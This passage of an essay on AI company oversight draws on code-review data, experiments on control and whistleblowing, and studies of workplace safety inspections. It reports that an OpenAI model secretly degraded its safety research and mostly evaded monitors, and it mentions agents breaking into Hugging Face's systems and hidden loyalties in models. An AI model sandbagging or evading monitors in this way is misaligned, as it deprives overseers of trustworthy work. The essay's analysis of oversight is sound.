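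The courts have split over what followed. In August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the measures had chilled speech. A month later an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under another law, according to the Associated Press's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing national security work. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the government opposed in mid-November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse thinks a rehearing is likely. Until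 Anthropic wins, federal contractors that rely on Claude face legal risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

Anthropic's leadership made the decision to refuse, so the dispute is weak evidence about what engineers can do. It is better evidence about competition between companies. As a separate company, Anthropic could refuse, publish its reasons and sue, but the Pentagon could look for a competitor that would agree. In a single state project, the Pentagon would have had no other supplier, but Amodei's objection might have been an internal memo that the public never saw.

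The appeals ruling also bears on what AI workers will refuse to do. Forethought wants developers to put rules against helping with coups in both their models and their government contracts. The appeals court accepted a developer's influence over its model's behaviour as a reason for the government to distrust it. A state that follows this reasoning will prefer models that refuse less, which are the models Davidson and colleagues worry about.

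### How much work AI has taken over

The premise about automation is the easiest to test because AI developers now publish figures on it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). Infobae, citing Anthropic's securities filing, reports that the company's share passed 90% in September 2026.

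People still do more of the work in research as a whole than in writing code. Anthropic estimates that Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, meaning that it completed most of a task from a general request while a person supervised, corrected and approved the work. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work. Claude's judgement is also improving. Anthropic tested whether it could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects, and its score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

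Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt. This is compatible with the other figures, since an engineer can direct a change without typing any of it. Together, the figures suggest that no leading developer has yet removed employees from the process. An executive who tried to build a hidden loyalty into a model would still run some risk of staff noticing. That risk is larger the more closely staff check what the AI produces.

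*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on this, although it comes from a business software company and not an AI developer. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their output with AI within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they take effect. By April 2026 the average developer's output had doubled and the company's total volume had reached 3.1 times its early 2025 level. The number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as much to review.

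| Share of code changes | Before the mandate | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

For every 100 changes in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026. Given these shares, the number that took effect or closed without any human review grew ninefold, from about 11 to about 99, while the number on which a human reviewer had commented rose from 39 to about 65.

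None of this produced a visible fall in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix soon after an AI-written change than to open a new feature. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop, but caution that both measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The measures are even less useful for detecting the dangers discussed here, because a hidden loyalty, or a training change that slightly weakened a safeguard, would not crash anything, so nobody would have a reason to reverse it.

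Reviewers elsewhere describe similar pressure. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed 239 reviewers, and 77.8% said they had more changes to review since AI-written ones became common. Developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said the burden can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. Those who used AI to help review had no less difficulty keeping up. These accounts are self-reported, but they fit the records from He and colleagues' company.

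The evidence from AI developers is anecdotal. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". An Anthropic employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to". Such an engineer still counts as the human who supervises and approves the work, because Anthropic's definition of work led by Claude does not require the supervisor to understand the result.

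An AI given safety review may also lower the quality of its work without saying so. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done this on some safety research, and that the company's monitors had mostly missed it. OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts about the work, and thought that openly refusing many of the tasks would arguably have been right. This complicates the fear that AI workers will obey any order. But the model gave OpenAI poor results without warning, whereas an engineer who refuses a task usually gives a reason her employer can dispute.

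### Measuring human review

The companies' figures cover how much AI produces, how much of the work it does and how often people intervene. According to Bodkin and colleagues, none of them measures whether staff understand what they approve. The intervention rate comes closest, but an engineer may intervene because she has found a flaw in the reasoning or merely because a test failed. A falling rate could mean better work or less checking, as could a falling number of safety reports.

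Bodkin and colleagues propose to measure understanding directly. Independent auditors would choose a piece of finished work and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they could not, any release that depended on the work would have to wait. The sample could be small. If a quarter of a company's work would fail, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure.

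An engineer might understand her own work and still miss sabotage in it. In a proposal that Bodkin and colleagues discuss, Chan and colleagues suggest that a company direct an AI system to secretly undermine the company's research, then see whether its oversight catches the attempt. The drug company manager who slipped weak samples into the laboratory used the same method. Running the test once with human reviewers and once with only automated checks would show how much the reviewers still add.

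## Laboratory and field experiments on control, responsibility and reporting

Psychologists and economists have tested whether people put in less effort when they are controlled or when someone else is also checking. Their experiments used planted faults, invented complaints and games played for money. Most participants were students, and none were AI engineers.

### Control and effort

Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, designed a game for two players, a principal and an agent. The agent starts with 120 points and decides how many to give the principal, who starts with none. Each point given is worth two to the principal, so giving resembles effort at work, which benefits the employer more than it burdens the employee. Before the agent decides, the principal can impose a minimum, such as 10 points, or leave the agent free to give any amount. An agent who cared only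 about money would give exactly the minimum if there were one and nothing otherwise, so the principal would always earn more by imposing it.

Setting a minimum often did not benefit the principal. Agents gave an average of 17.5 points when the principal set a minimum of 10, and 23 when the principal set no minimum. The minimum forced selfish agents to give something, but many generous agents cut their gifts, and principals lost more from those cuts than they gained from the selfish agents.

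Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated the experiment four times, with 476 students in all. They largely confirmed that control puts some people off, but the loss was usually too small to cancel the benefit of the minimum. An invented group of six generous and four selfish agents shows how both results can arise from the same behaviour:

| | Each generous agent gives | Each selfish agent gives | Average |
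|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 35 | 0 | 21 |
| Minimum of 10, strong resentment | 20 | 10 | 16 |
| Minimum of 10, mild resentment | 30 | 10 | 22 |

The average may be the wrong measure for safety review. The generous agents correspond to engineers who investigate an odd log entry without being asked, and a subtle danger may be found only because one of them kept looking. In the bottom row of the table, the average has risen but every generous agent is doing less. A compulsory checklist could have the same effect on a safety team, though it would still be worth having if most dangers arose in teams that previously checked nothing.

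Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also gave their participants a questionnaire about how motivated they would feel in imaginary jobs with and without control. The answers matched the original study, with control doing more damage than it did in the game. To find out why, the researchers ran the game with another 228 people and paid everyone a flat fee, so that giving points away cost them nothing. The hidden costs of control now clearly outweighed the benefits. People may exaggerate their resentment when expressing it costs them no money, which would be a reason to discount surveys in which staff predict how they would react to new rules. But a salaried engineer's pay does not fall with each extra hour she spends reading logs either, so the flat-fee version may be closer to her situation than the original game.

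People resent some kinds of control less than others. In *Legitimacy of Control*, Schnedler and Vadovic (2011) predicted that agents would accept a required minimum contribution more readily if it did not single them out, or if it protected something the principal already owned. Their experiments confirmed both predictions. In another version of the game, the minimum no longer reduced agents' voluntary contributions when it bound the principal as well. By analogy, engineers should accept a rule that nobody, including the chief executive, may start a risky training run without a second signature. The same rule would look like punishment if it applied only to one team after a disagreement with management. These findings also refine Frey's theory about distrust, since people seem to object specifically to being suspected personally.

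### Inspecting what somebody else inspects

*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) reports two experiments on social shirking, the tendency Sagan feared among nuclear guards. Participants did several tasks at once, including cross-checking an automated system for failures. Some worked alone and others with a partner. Some of those with partners believed that only the team's result would count, while others expected feedback on their own performance.

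The people who expected only a team result made fewer cross-checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even with both partners' finds combined, the pairs did no better than individuals. If partners missed failures independently, two people who each found 25% fewer failures would together still find more than one person working alone, unless that person was already catching at least about 89% of failures. So either the people working alone caught that many, or partners tended to miss the same failures, or the experiments were too small to detect a modest gain.

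Participants who expected individual feedback monitored about as well as people working alone, and pairs then found more failures than individuals. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, a related study from the Technical University of Berlin, reports a similar pattern, but the promise of feedback reduced the slackening without clearly removing it. A company that adds a second reviewer could therefore limit the slackening by telling each reviewer afterwards which problems they missed.

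In those experiments the partners worked at the same time. People may relax in a different way when they receive work that somebody has already checked. Cymek and Manzey (2022) had pairs check the quality of chemical products, with one partner checking after the other. Second checkers who saw that their partner made almost no mistakes checked less and less often, and missed more of the remaining defects than people who worked alone.

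Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, replaced the first checker with a robot. Their experiment is the closest that researchers have come to testing the crowding out of review. The 42 students in the final sample each spent about 90 minutes searching 320 pictures of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. The pictures were blurred except inside a small square that participants moved with a mouse, so the researchers knew which parts each person had looked at. One group worked alone. The other group received boards on which a robot arm had supposedly marked the defects in red. The researchers had actually placed the marks themselves. They marked the defects correctly for the first three quarters of the session, then left five unmarked in the last quarter.

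People working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five unmarked defects, while people working after the robot found 3.3. Yet both groups uncovered about nine-tenths of each board, took about the same time, and said they had tried hard and felt responsible. Cymek and colleagues suspect that people in the robot group kept moving the square but paid less attention to what it revealed. A manager who judged safety review by hours spent, files opened or forms signed would miss a similar difference in performance.

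The result is fragile. The published p-value of 0.029 fits a one-sided test, which counts only a difference in the expected direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.07. The one-sided test is defensible because the researchers had predicted the direction in advance, but their predictions that people paired with the robot would search less of each board and spend less time on it both failed. In an earlier experiment by Onnasch and Panayotidis, people who filled gift bags alongside a robot worked as fast and as accurately as people working alone. The participants in the circuit board study also sat behind a partition and never dealt directly with the robot. They knew they were in an experiment, which tends to keep people alert. Cymek told Robohub that measuring the size of the problem would require tests in real workplaces, with skilled workers who routinely share their work with robots.

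Taken at face value, the figures show that the first check crowded out some human attention but still made the outcome safer. The supposed robot marked 91 of the 96 defects and people added 3.3, so together they caught about 98%, assuming that nobody deleted a correct mark. People working alone caught about 80%. If the people in the robot group had stayed fully alert, about 0.8 defects would have escaped instead of 1.7. Their inattention therefore roughly doubled the number of missed defects, but this loss was much smaller than the benefit of the first check.

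That conclusion depends on a very good first checker. If people relaxed just as much after a worse one, the checker would have to catch about 55% of defects for the pair to do better than one alert person, though people would probably relax less after seeing it make mistakes. The greater danger is a checker that performs almost perfectly on familiar problems, earns people's trust and then misses a new kind of problem. The researchers simulated this in the last quarter. Automated monitors at AI companies could easily fit this description.

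The robot study tested people who checked work second, after a robot, whereas engineers at an AI company often check first and pass their work up to a central office. Those engineers may relax too, but they have not watched the central office succeed hundreds of times. The robot also had no authority over anyone. The experiment applies best when automated monitoring has already cleared a training run and an engineer has to decide whether to check it herself.

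### Reporting a superior

An engineer who has found a danger may still keep quiet about it. Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, studied that decision with 471 participants in California. Groups of three formed firms and first did puzzles together to build loyalty. One member became the manager and the other two employees, who did sums to earn money for themselves and for a shared fund. The manager could double the fund by solving harder problems, or by "breaking the law", which took 2 points from each of six people who played the public. The employees received half of the fund, so they profited from the crime.

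Each employee had to say in advance whether she would report a manager who broke the law. If she reported, she lost 5 points and the manager lost 14, and the victims got nothing back. In some sessions a reporter also received a reward of 10 points, for a net gain of 5. In some sessions, members of the public could send her a smiling or frowning face. The researchers also varied whether the public knew that the manager's crime had cost them money.

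Butler and colleagues found that rewards made reporting significantly more likely and did little to weaken the motives connected with public approval. The prospect of being judged encouraged reporting when the public knew about the harm and discouraged it when the public did not, apparently because employees expected to look like heroes in the first case and informers in the second. An engineer worried about an unreleased model faces the second case, since outsiders cannot see the danger and may notice only that she has turned on her colleagues. The experiment therefore supports keeping her name confidential, at least until she or someone else can show the public the danger.

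Earlier research had suggested that paying people to report misconduct could backfire. In *The incentives matrix*, Feldman and Lobel (2010) used experimental surveys of a representative panel of employees to compare rewards, penalties for staying silent, a legal duty to report and protection from retaliation. They concluded that the best tool depends on how wrong people think the misconduct is. People who found it only mildly wrong needed a large reward to report it. When people found it deeply wrong, a reward could be unnecessary or even make them less willing to report, perhaps because it made a moral act look like a commercial one.

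The two studies may disagree because Feldman and Lobel asked about imaginary cases, while Butler and colleagues paid people according to their choices. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues found the same gap, with more crowding out when people answered hypothetical questions than when they played the game. But the crime in Butler's game took only a dollar from each victim, so probably few participants found it deeply wrong. An engineer who believes that a model could kill people has a much stronger moral motive that a payment could weaken, so the small effect in the game is poor evidence that she would react in the same way.

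Companies could avoid the problem by giving the reward to others instead of the whistleblower. In an experiment on internal reporting, Kelly, Lennard and Tian found that these prosocial rewards increased reporting and motivated people no less than cash. They found weak evidence that prosocial rewards work by making the report seem more moral, and no sign that cash works this way. If an engineer's report proved correct, an AI company could, for example, fund a safety project of the engineer's choice.

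Incentives to report misconduct don't help if the report never reaches anyone. Soltes (2020), in *Paper Versus Practice*, contacted the reporting lines of nearly 250 companies with four invented allegations of misconduct. According to ProMarket, a fifth of the companies had obstacles such as a disconnected phone line or an email address that bounced. At around 50 companies, an employee willing to risk retaliation could therefore still have failed to get through. These failures may have been unintentional, since a line that staff rarely use can break without anyone noticing.

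This is strong evidence about the reporting channels, because the companies did not know they were being tested. It is weaker evidence of whether a real employee would dare to call or whether the company would investigate her manager honestly. A board or regulator could cheaply run the same test on an AI company. The test would be more useful if the complaint described a technical danger that the person answering had to recognise and pass on.

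A working hotline can also do harm if reports have no consequences. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) describes a laboratory test in which the punishment for misconduct was mild and hesitant, as it usually is in practice. According to the paper, such systems use substantial resources and can make a company look compliant while misconduct is common.

### Highly paid experts with shares and strong beliefs

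Students in a laboratory differ from AI engineers in skill, but skill is probably the least important difference. Sarter and colleagues found that most of the experienced pilots they tested looked at the display showing their autopilot's mode and still failed to notice that the mode was wrong. Expertise evidently does not stop people from missing information they have looked at.

The effects of financial incentives are harder to extrapolate from the laboratory. Reporting the manager in Butler's game cost an employee $2.50, or about a fifth of the most she could earn from her own sums. An engineer who loses her job may give up several years' income and unvested shares. In the laboratory, a reward turned a small loss into a small gain, but that result is little help in estimating how large a reward would have to be to offset the engineer's losses.

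Shares could also change which dangers engineers report. In an experiment by Carpenter and colleagues (2017), sharing profits with employees encouraged them to report co-workers who were shirking, because shirking cost everyone money. Shares might encourage an engineer to report a flaw that would embarrass the company after release. But they give her a reason not to report a danger if doing so would delay a profitable model whose risks fall mainly on outsiders.

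Engineers' strong beliefs about the danger of AI could protect review or make it more fragile. In research on social loafing, people shirk less in groups when they consider the task valuable and more when their contribution seems redundant. An engineer who thinks her checks might prevent a disaster is therefore likely to keep checking, unless the central office appears to run the same checks better. She may also react worse than most to being controlled, because in Falk and Kosfeld's game the agents who had been giving the most had the most goodwill to withdraw. Believing that AI is dangerous does not always make an engineer more cautious, since she may also believe that her company has to stay ahead of a more reckless rival.

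An AI company could test these possibilities on its own staff. It could plant harmless faults in its training runs, tell a randomly chosen half of its teams that a central group would also check their logs, and compare how many faults each half found. If the true difference were as large as in the circuit board study, the company would need roughly 80 planted faults in each half for an 80% chance of detecting it, and more if teams differed widely in skill.

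## Statistical studies of inspection, worker voice and internal reporting

Governments have inspected mines and factories for decades, and researchers have used the inspection records to study whether workers do less about safety when the state does more. Others have counted the problems that staff report inside hospitals and companies, and have studied who uncovers corporate fraud.

### The effect of inspections on injuries

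If inspections made workers and managers less careful, and this outweighed the inspector's improvements, injuries would rise after a visit. This is hard to test because inspectors usually go where accidents have already happened. But between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Levine told a congressional committee that the inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries a year and 26% lower injury costs, and the improvement seemed to last at least five years. The sample covered only single-site firms with ten or more employees in one state.

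A larger follow-up trial by the same researchers found a smaller effect. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes the trial, which covered 13,251 hazardous workplaces under the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Workplaces that OSHA randomly chose for inspection had 3% fewer injuries serious enough to keep people off work, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). About a fifth of them were never inspected, and OSHA later visited about a quarter of the workplaces it had not chosen, so an actual visit probably reduced injuries somewhat more than this. The effect of inspections may also change over time. Gray and Mendeloff (2005), in *The Declining Effects of Osha Inspections on Manufacturing Injuries, 1979–1998*, estimated that an inspection ending in a penalty cut lost-workday injuries by 19%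 in 1979–85, 11% in 1987–91 and a statistically insignificant 1% in 1992–98. They could not fully explain the decline.

None of these results suggests that inspections did net harm, but the studies of random inspections could miss one kind of crowding out. Every firm in California's dangerous industries knew that an inspector might come. If that made workers less watchful, it did so at both inspected and uninspected firms, and comparing the two groups would not reveal the effect.

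### Unions and inspectors

American workers can ask OSHA for an inspection and have a representative accompany the inspector. *Enforcing OSHA* (Weil 1991) compared union and non-union manufacturing plants in 1985 and found that union plants were much more likely to have an inspection and a worker representative present. The violations and penalties that followed also differed greatly between the two groups. The opposite pattern might be expected if state oversight replaced workers' own efforts, because union workers are better organised to look after themselves. Weil attributes their greater use of these rights to the protection that unions give people who complain, and to unions acting on workers' behalf.

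Dangerous plants may attract both unions and inspectors, so unionized workplaces could be inspected more often even if unions had no effect. Sojourner and Yang's *Effects of Union Certification on Workplace-Safety Enforcement* therefore compares workplaces where a union narrowly won a recognition vote with those where it narrowly lost. From a sample of 31,052 workplaces, it estimates that a win led to 7.2 more inspections a year per 1,000 workplaces, on top of an average of about 30. All of the increase came from inspections that followed complaints. When inspectors came, a union representative was 27 percentage points more likely to accompany them if the union had won.

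The complaints do not seem to have been frivolous, since union victories did not change the share of inspections that found a violation. The comparison is flawed because vote shares cluster suspiciously around 50%, which suggests that employers or unions sometimes influenced close results. But workplaces where the union won had similar safety records before the vote to those where it lost, and excluding the closest elections gave similar results.

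Worker voice and state inspection therefore complemented each other in these workplaces. In *Are mandated health and safety committees substitutes for or supplements to labor*, Weil (1999) found further evidence of this in Oregon, where enforcement rose considerably in union workplaces but only slightly elsewhere after the state made employers set up safety committees in 1991.

### Unions and deaths in coal mines

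More inspections and complaints are useful only if they prevent harm. *Coal Mine Safety* (Morantz, 2013) examines whether they do in 2,635 underground American coal mines, 355 of them unionised for at least part of the period from 1993 to 2010. Local committees of the main miners' union carry out their own inspections, accompany government inspectors and can, in extreme cases, shut a dangerous section of a mine, which is a form of stop-work authority.

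The apparent effect of a union depends on which injuries one counts. The table compares union mines with similar non-union mines and lists first the injuries that are easiest to leave out of the records.

| Type of harm | Rate in union mines compared with non-union mines |
|---|---|
| Non-traumatic injuries, such as repetitive strain | 35% higher |
| All injuries | 15% higher |
| Traumatic injuries, such as fractures and amputations | 24% lower |
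| Deaths | 65% lower |

Managers can discourage miners from reporting a minor injury such as a sore back, but they can hardly hide a death. Most likely, union mines were safer and also reported more of their minor injuries. A researcher who looked only at total injuries would have concluded that unions made mining more dangerous, as several earlier studies seemed to show.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals are 14% to 32% for traumatic injuries and 29% to 83% for deaths. Morantz could not measure miners' age, experience or pay in each mine, any of which might explain part of the difference. If dangerous mines are more likely to unionise, as most researchers believe, the true benefit is larger than the estimate.

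Comparing the same mines with and without a union removes fixed differences between mines. In the 164 mines that gained or lost a union, deaths were still much lower under a union, but the difference in traumatic injuries was small and statistically insignificant. Morantz gives these results little weight because more than half of such mines were also going through a major disruption, such as a new owner or a halving of output.

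More intensive inspections of union mines may help explain the union's apparent effect on safety. The miners' own efforts probably mattered too, because the extra scrutiny was weakest in large mines, where the apparent effect was strongest. The benefit for traumatic injuries was small in the mid-1990s and grew to more than 30% only afterwards, decades after the 1969 law that set up federal enforcement. A union official told Morantz that building a strong safety culture can take a generation.

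### Evidence that inspection and worker voice replace each other

By contrast, Gray and Mendeloff found that inspections reduced injuries more in non-union plants than in union plants. *What Unions Do for Regulation* (Morantz 2017), a review of the research, suggests that unions may already have improved safety, leaving inspectors less to add. If so, inspections and unions were partial substitutes in the plants studied. This would not show that inspections crowded out union workers' own efforts, because Gray and Mendeloff's finding would look the same if those workers had kept up all their efforts.

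State oversight might crowd out worker voice more slowly. Morantz's review describes a paradox that Masters and Delaney identified, in which unions that win laws protecting all workers give each worker less reason to join. An engineer might see less need to organise with colleagues once a regulator existed. Comparing injuries before and after an inspection would not detect this effect, because it would take years and also reach uninspected workplaces.

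Not all studies find that unions improve safety. Sojourner and Yang cite work by Li, Rohlin and Singleton, who also compared close union votes and found no effect on accident rates. Morantz's review suggests that results may differ because studies count different injuries. Those that count deaths and severe injuries usually find union workplaces safer, while those that count all injuries often find the opposite, probably because non-union firms under-report minor ones.

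### Why a low number of reports can mean silence

Amy Edmondson, who studies how teams learn, found the same problem in hospitals. She expected better-led units to make fewer medication errors, but across eight units, detected error rates were higher where members thought more highly of their nurse manager and their unit. According to Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary of her 1996 study, Edmondson concluded that the number of detected errors depends both on how many errors people make and on how willing they are to report them.

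Suppose one unit makes 40 errors and reports 60% of them, while another makes 80 and reports 20%. The first records 24 errors and the second 16, so the unit with twice as many errors appears safer.

The sample of eight units was small, and the numbers alone could not establish whether the better-led units made more mistakes or just reported more of them. To check, a second researcher, who did not know Edmondson's findings or hypothesis, studied the units independently. CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior* reports that nurses in the two units with the most reported errors described mistakes as natural and normal to document. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* quotes a nurse in one of the more punitive units who had made an error as saying, "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad".

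These differences appeared between units of the same hospital. Edmondson considers the degree of openness about mistakes a feature of each small work group, typically of four to twenty people. If so, an AI company's leaders could adopt a good policy and still have some teams that report almost nothing, and they could not tell which ones from the company-wide total.

The state can also change how much people report. In the late 1980s OSHA fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping. Levine told the committee that the injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants then more than doubled. The fines had apparently made firms report more honestly, since the plants had probably not become twice as dangerous. Fining firms for every recorded injury might have made them report less honestly. Because enforcement can affect what firms record, Levine and colleagues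 took their injury figures from compensation claims instead of firms' logs.

### Internal reports and corporate fraud

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 American public companies. When a company's use of its reporting system was one standard deviation higher, it had 3.8% fewer pending lawsuits the following year and paid 9.1% less in settlements, according to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*. Stubben and Welch see a high number of reports as a sign that managers are trying to deal with problems early.

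The correlation is modest, and the reporting systems may not be the cause. Well-run companies may both encourage reports and attract fewer lawsuits, and the companies that used their systems more were also older and more profitable. Still, the finding is evidence against treating a lack of reports as success. NAVEX Global (2018), which sells reporting systems, republished an article in which many leadership teams said they aimed for zero reports, a target that a company can easily reach by not telling employees that the system exists.

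Fraud research shows how much outside authorities depend on people with inside knowledge. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined frauds reported at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees uncovered 17% of the 216 cases, more than any other group, while the American financial markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), uncovered 6.6%, according to Whistleblowers Blog's *University of Chicago researcher finds whistleblowers are best detectors of fraud* (2010). Industry-specific regulators uncovered more cases than the SEC. In an earlier draft with slightly different figures, Dyck and colleagues credited them with 16% of cases and employees with 19%.

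The sample leaves out frauds that nobody discovered and those that a company quietly stopped after an employee complained internally. It therefore can't show how often internal reporting works.

The 2007 draft also shows how a change in shares can look like crowding out. People and bodies with an explicit duty to look for fraud uncovered 35% of cases before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened American rules on auditing and company accounts, and slightly more than half afterwards. The share uncovered by everyone else, including employees, therefore fell, but employees may have been uncovering just as many frauds as before.

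### Paying people to report to the state

Whistleblower rewards test crowding out more directly, because they give staff a reason to bypass their employer. Since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the SEC has offered whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. The older False Claims Act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf when someone has defrauded it, and keep part of the proceeds.

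Business groups argue that such rewards undermine companies' own systems. The Institute for Legal Reform's *Proposed Amendments to the False Claims Act* (2020) objects that employees can ignore internal reporting rules and go straight to court, and proposes capping the reward at 10% for those who do. The cap would encourage people to report internally first, but it would penalise employees whose company's hotline did not work, as Soltes found at a fifth of the companies he tested. The National Whistleblower Center (2019), which campaigns for whistleblowers, argues, by contrast, that the False Claims Act strongly encourages companies to run effective compliance programmes. A manager has more reason to take an internal warning seriously if the employee could be paid for reporting the problem outside the company.

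Research supports parts of both arguments. Dyck and colleagues found that rewards for exposing fraud against the government helped uncover it without increasing frivolous lawsuits. Work by Heemin Lee suggests that state laws offering such rewards can help deter fraud, according to Chicago Booth's *Do Corporate Whistle-Blower Laws Actually Deter Fraud?*. But companies whose staff used internal hotlines more had fewer reports to regulators, according to an interview with Welch in FCPA Compliance Report's *Advantages of a Whistleblower Hotline*. If staff treat the two routes as alternatives, rewarding reports to regulators could draw reports away from internal hotlines. However, the same pattern would appear if staff went to regulators only when the internal route had failed, in which case rewards would draw few reports away from a hotline that worked.

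None of these studies compares internal reports before and after the SEC began offering rewards, so they do not settle whether the rewards led staff to report to the SEC instead of their employers. Hotline records like those that Stubben and Welch used, which cover about 15 years, could help researchers compare companies where the rewards applied with similar ones where they did not. Even then, a fall in internal reports could mean that staff were going straight to the SEC or that the rewards had deterred fraud. To help separate these explanations, researchers could ask the SEC's whistleblowers whether they had first told their employer, and compare their answers with those of people who reported before the rewards existed.

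A fall in internal reporting might also be worth accepting. Suppose that of 100 employees who know about a fraud, 30 tell only their company and 5 tell only the government. If rewards changed those numbers to 24 and 16, internal reporting would fall by a fifth, but 40 people would speak up instead of 35. Whether that was an improvement would depend on whether the company or the government could act sooner. Losing internal reports would matter more for an AI danger that a team could fix in an afternoon than for a fraud that the company's managers were committing.

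### Applying the results to AI companies

Researchers can't study AI catastrophes the way they study injuries. Suppose each company has a 1% chance of a catastrophic failure each year and a new form of oversight halves it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a study would need about 4,700 company-years with the new oversight and as many without it. With five companies in each group, that would take more than 900 years.

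Lesser incidents, such as a model reaching the internet without permission, are common enough to count. But most become known only if somebody reports them, so Edmondson's warning applies to AI companies. Morantz's comparison of minor injuries with deaths suggests a way round this problem. Some AI incidents are hard for a company to hide because outsiders notice them, as Hugging Face did when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. If a company centralised its oversight and outsiders then detected fewer incidents while staff reported more small ones, that would resemble the pattern in union mines. If staff instead made fewer reports and outsiders detected no fewer incidents, that would suggest crowding out.

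The finding that unions bring in inspectors applies less directly to AI companies, because few AI engineers belong to a union. Engineers whom rival companies want to hire have some protection if they complain, but that doesn't give them an organisation that can file the complaint or accompany the inspector. Inspectors of AI companies would also depend on insiders to tell them where to look, so a state that didn't protect the people who complained would probably get less from its inspectors than OSHA gets in a union plant.

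The estimates of how many injuries an inspection prevents are a poor guide to how much inspecting AI developers would improve safety. A factory inspector can see that a machine lacks a guard and order the owner to fit one, while experts still disagree about how to tell whether a new model is dangerous. The SEC's whistleblower rewards also fit AI badly, because they come from the penalties it collects, and an unreleased model may be dangerous without breaking any law or costing anybody money. An engineer who reported such a model would get no reward, so a scheme for AI whistleblowers would need another source of money and another way to judge what a warning was worth.

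## Accident investigations in spaceflight, aviation and nuclear power

Reports on major accidents bear on an old dispute about whether dangerous work is safer under central or local control.

### Normal accidents and high reliability

The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979. The theory is based on two properties of a system, which Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) describe in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. Interactive complexity means that the parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can quickly understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part rapidly alters others, leaving little time to correct a mistake. Perrow held that a system with both properties will eventually have an accident that nobody could have foreseen or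 prevented.

The two properties require opposite kinds of control. The people on the spot need freedom to investigate and improvise when parts interact unexpectedly, but trouble that spreads in seconds requires central command, because everyone has to carry out a prepared response immediately.

| | Little time to recover | Plenty of time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable interactions | Central control works best (a dam) | Either works (an assembly line) |
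| Unpredictable interactions | Needs central and local control at once (a nuclear plant) | Local control works best (a university) |

Perrow thought that no organisation could provide both kinds of control at once. He concluded that society should not build such systems if an accident would be catastrophic.

High-reliability researchers, among them Todd La Porte, Paula Consolini, Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick, replied that some organisations do combine central control with local autonomy. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and reported that rank governs routine work but decisions pass to whoever has the expertise when something goes wrong. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier can abort a landing. According to *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), high-reliability theory resolves Perrow's dilemma by centralising goals and giving operators a high level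 of autonomy. Training and a shared culture then replace much of central command, because people who have learned the same priorities respond in similar ways without waiting for orders.

Dulac and colleagues doubt that these organisations refute Perrow, because their work is neither very complex nor tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart and divide the sky into sectors, so that they can correct a mistake before it matters. A carrier in peacetime can postpone its flights. The sailor's authority is also narrow, since she can stop a landing but cannot order one. The carrier evidence therefore supports stop-work authority much better than it supports local control in general. Where local decisions affect one another, letting people make them independently can cause an accident. Before the Zeebrugge ferry disaster in 1987, the people responsible for the ship's design,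 its cargo, its timetable and the harbour made decisions without knowing how they would combine.

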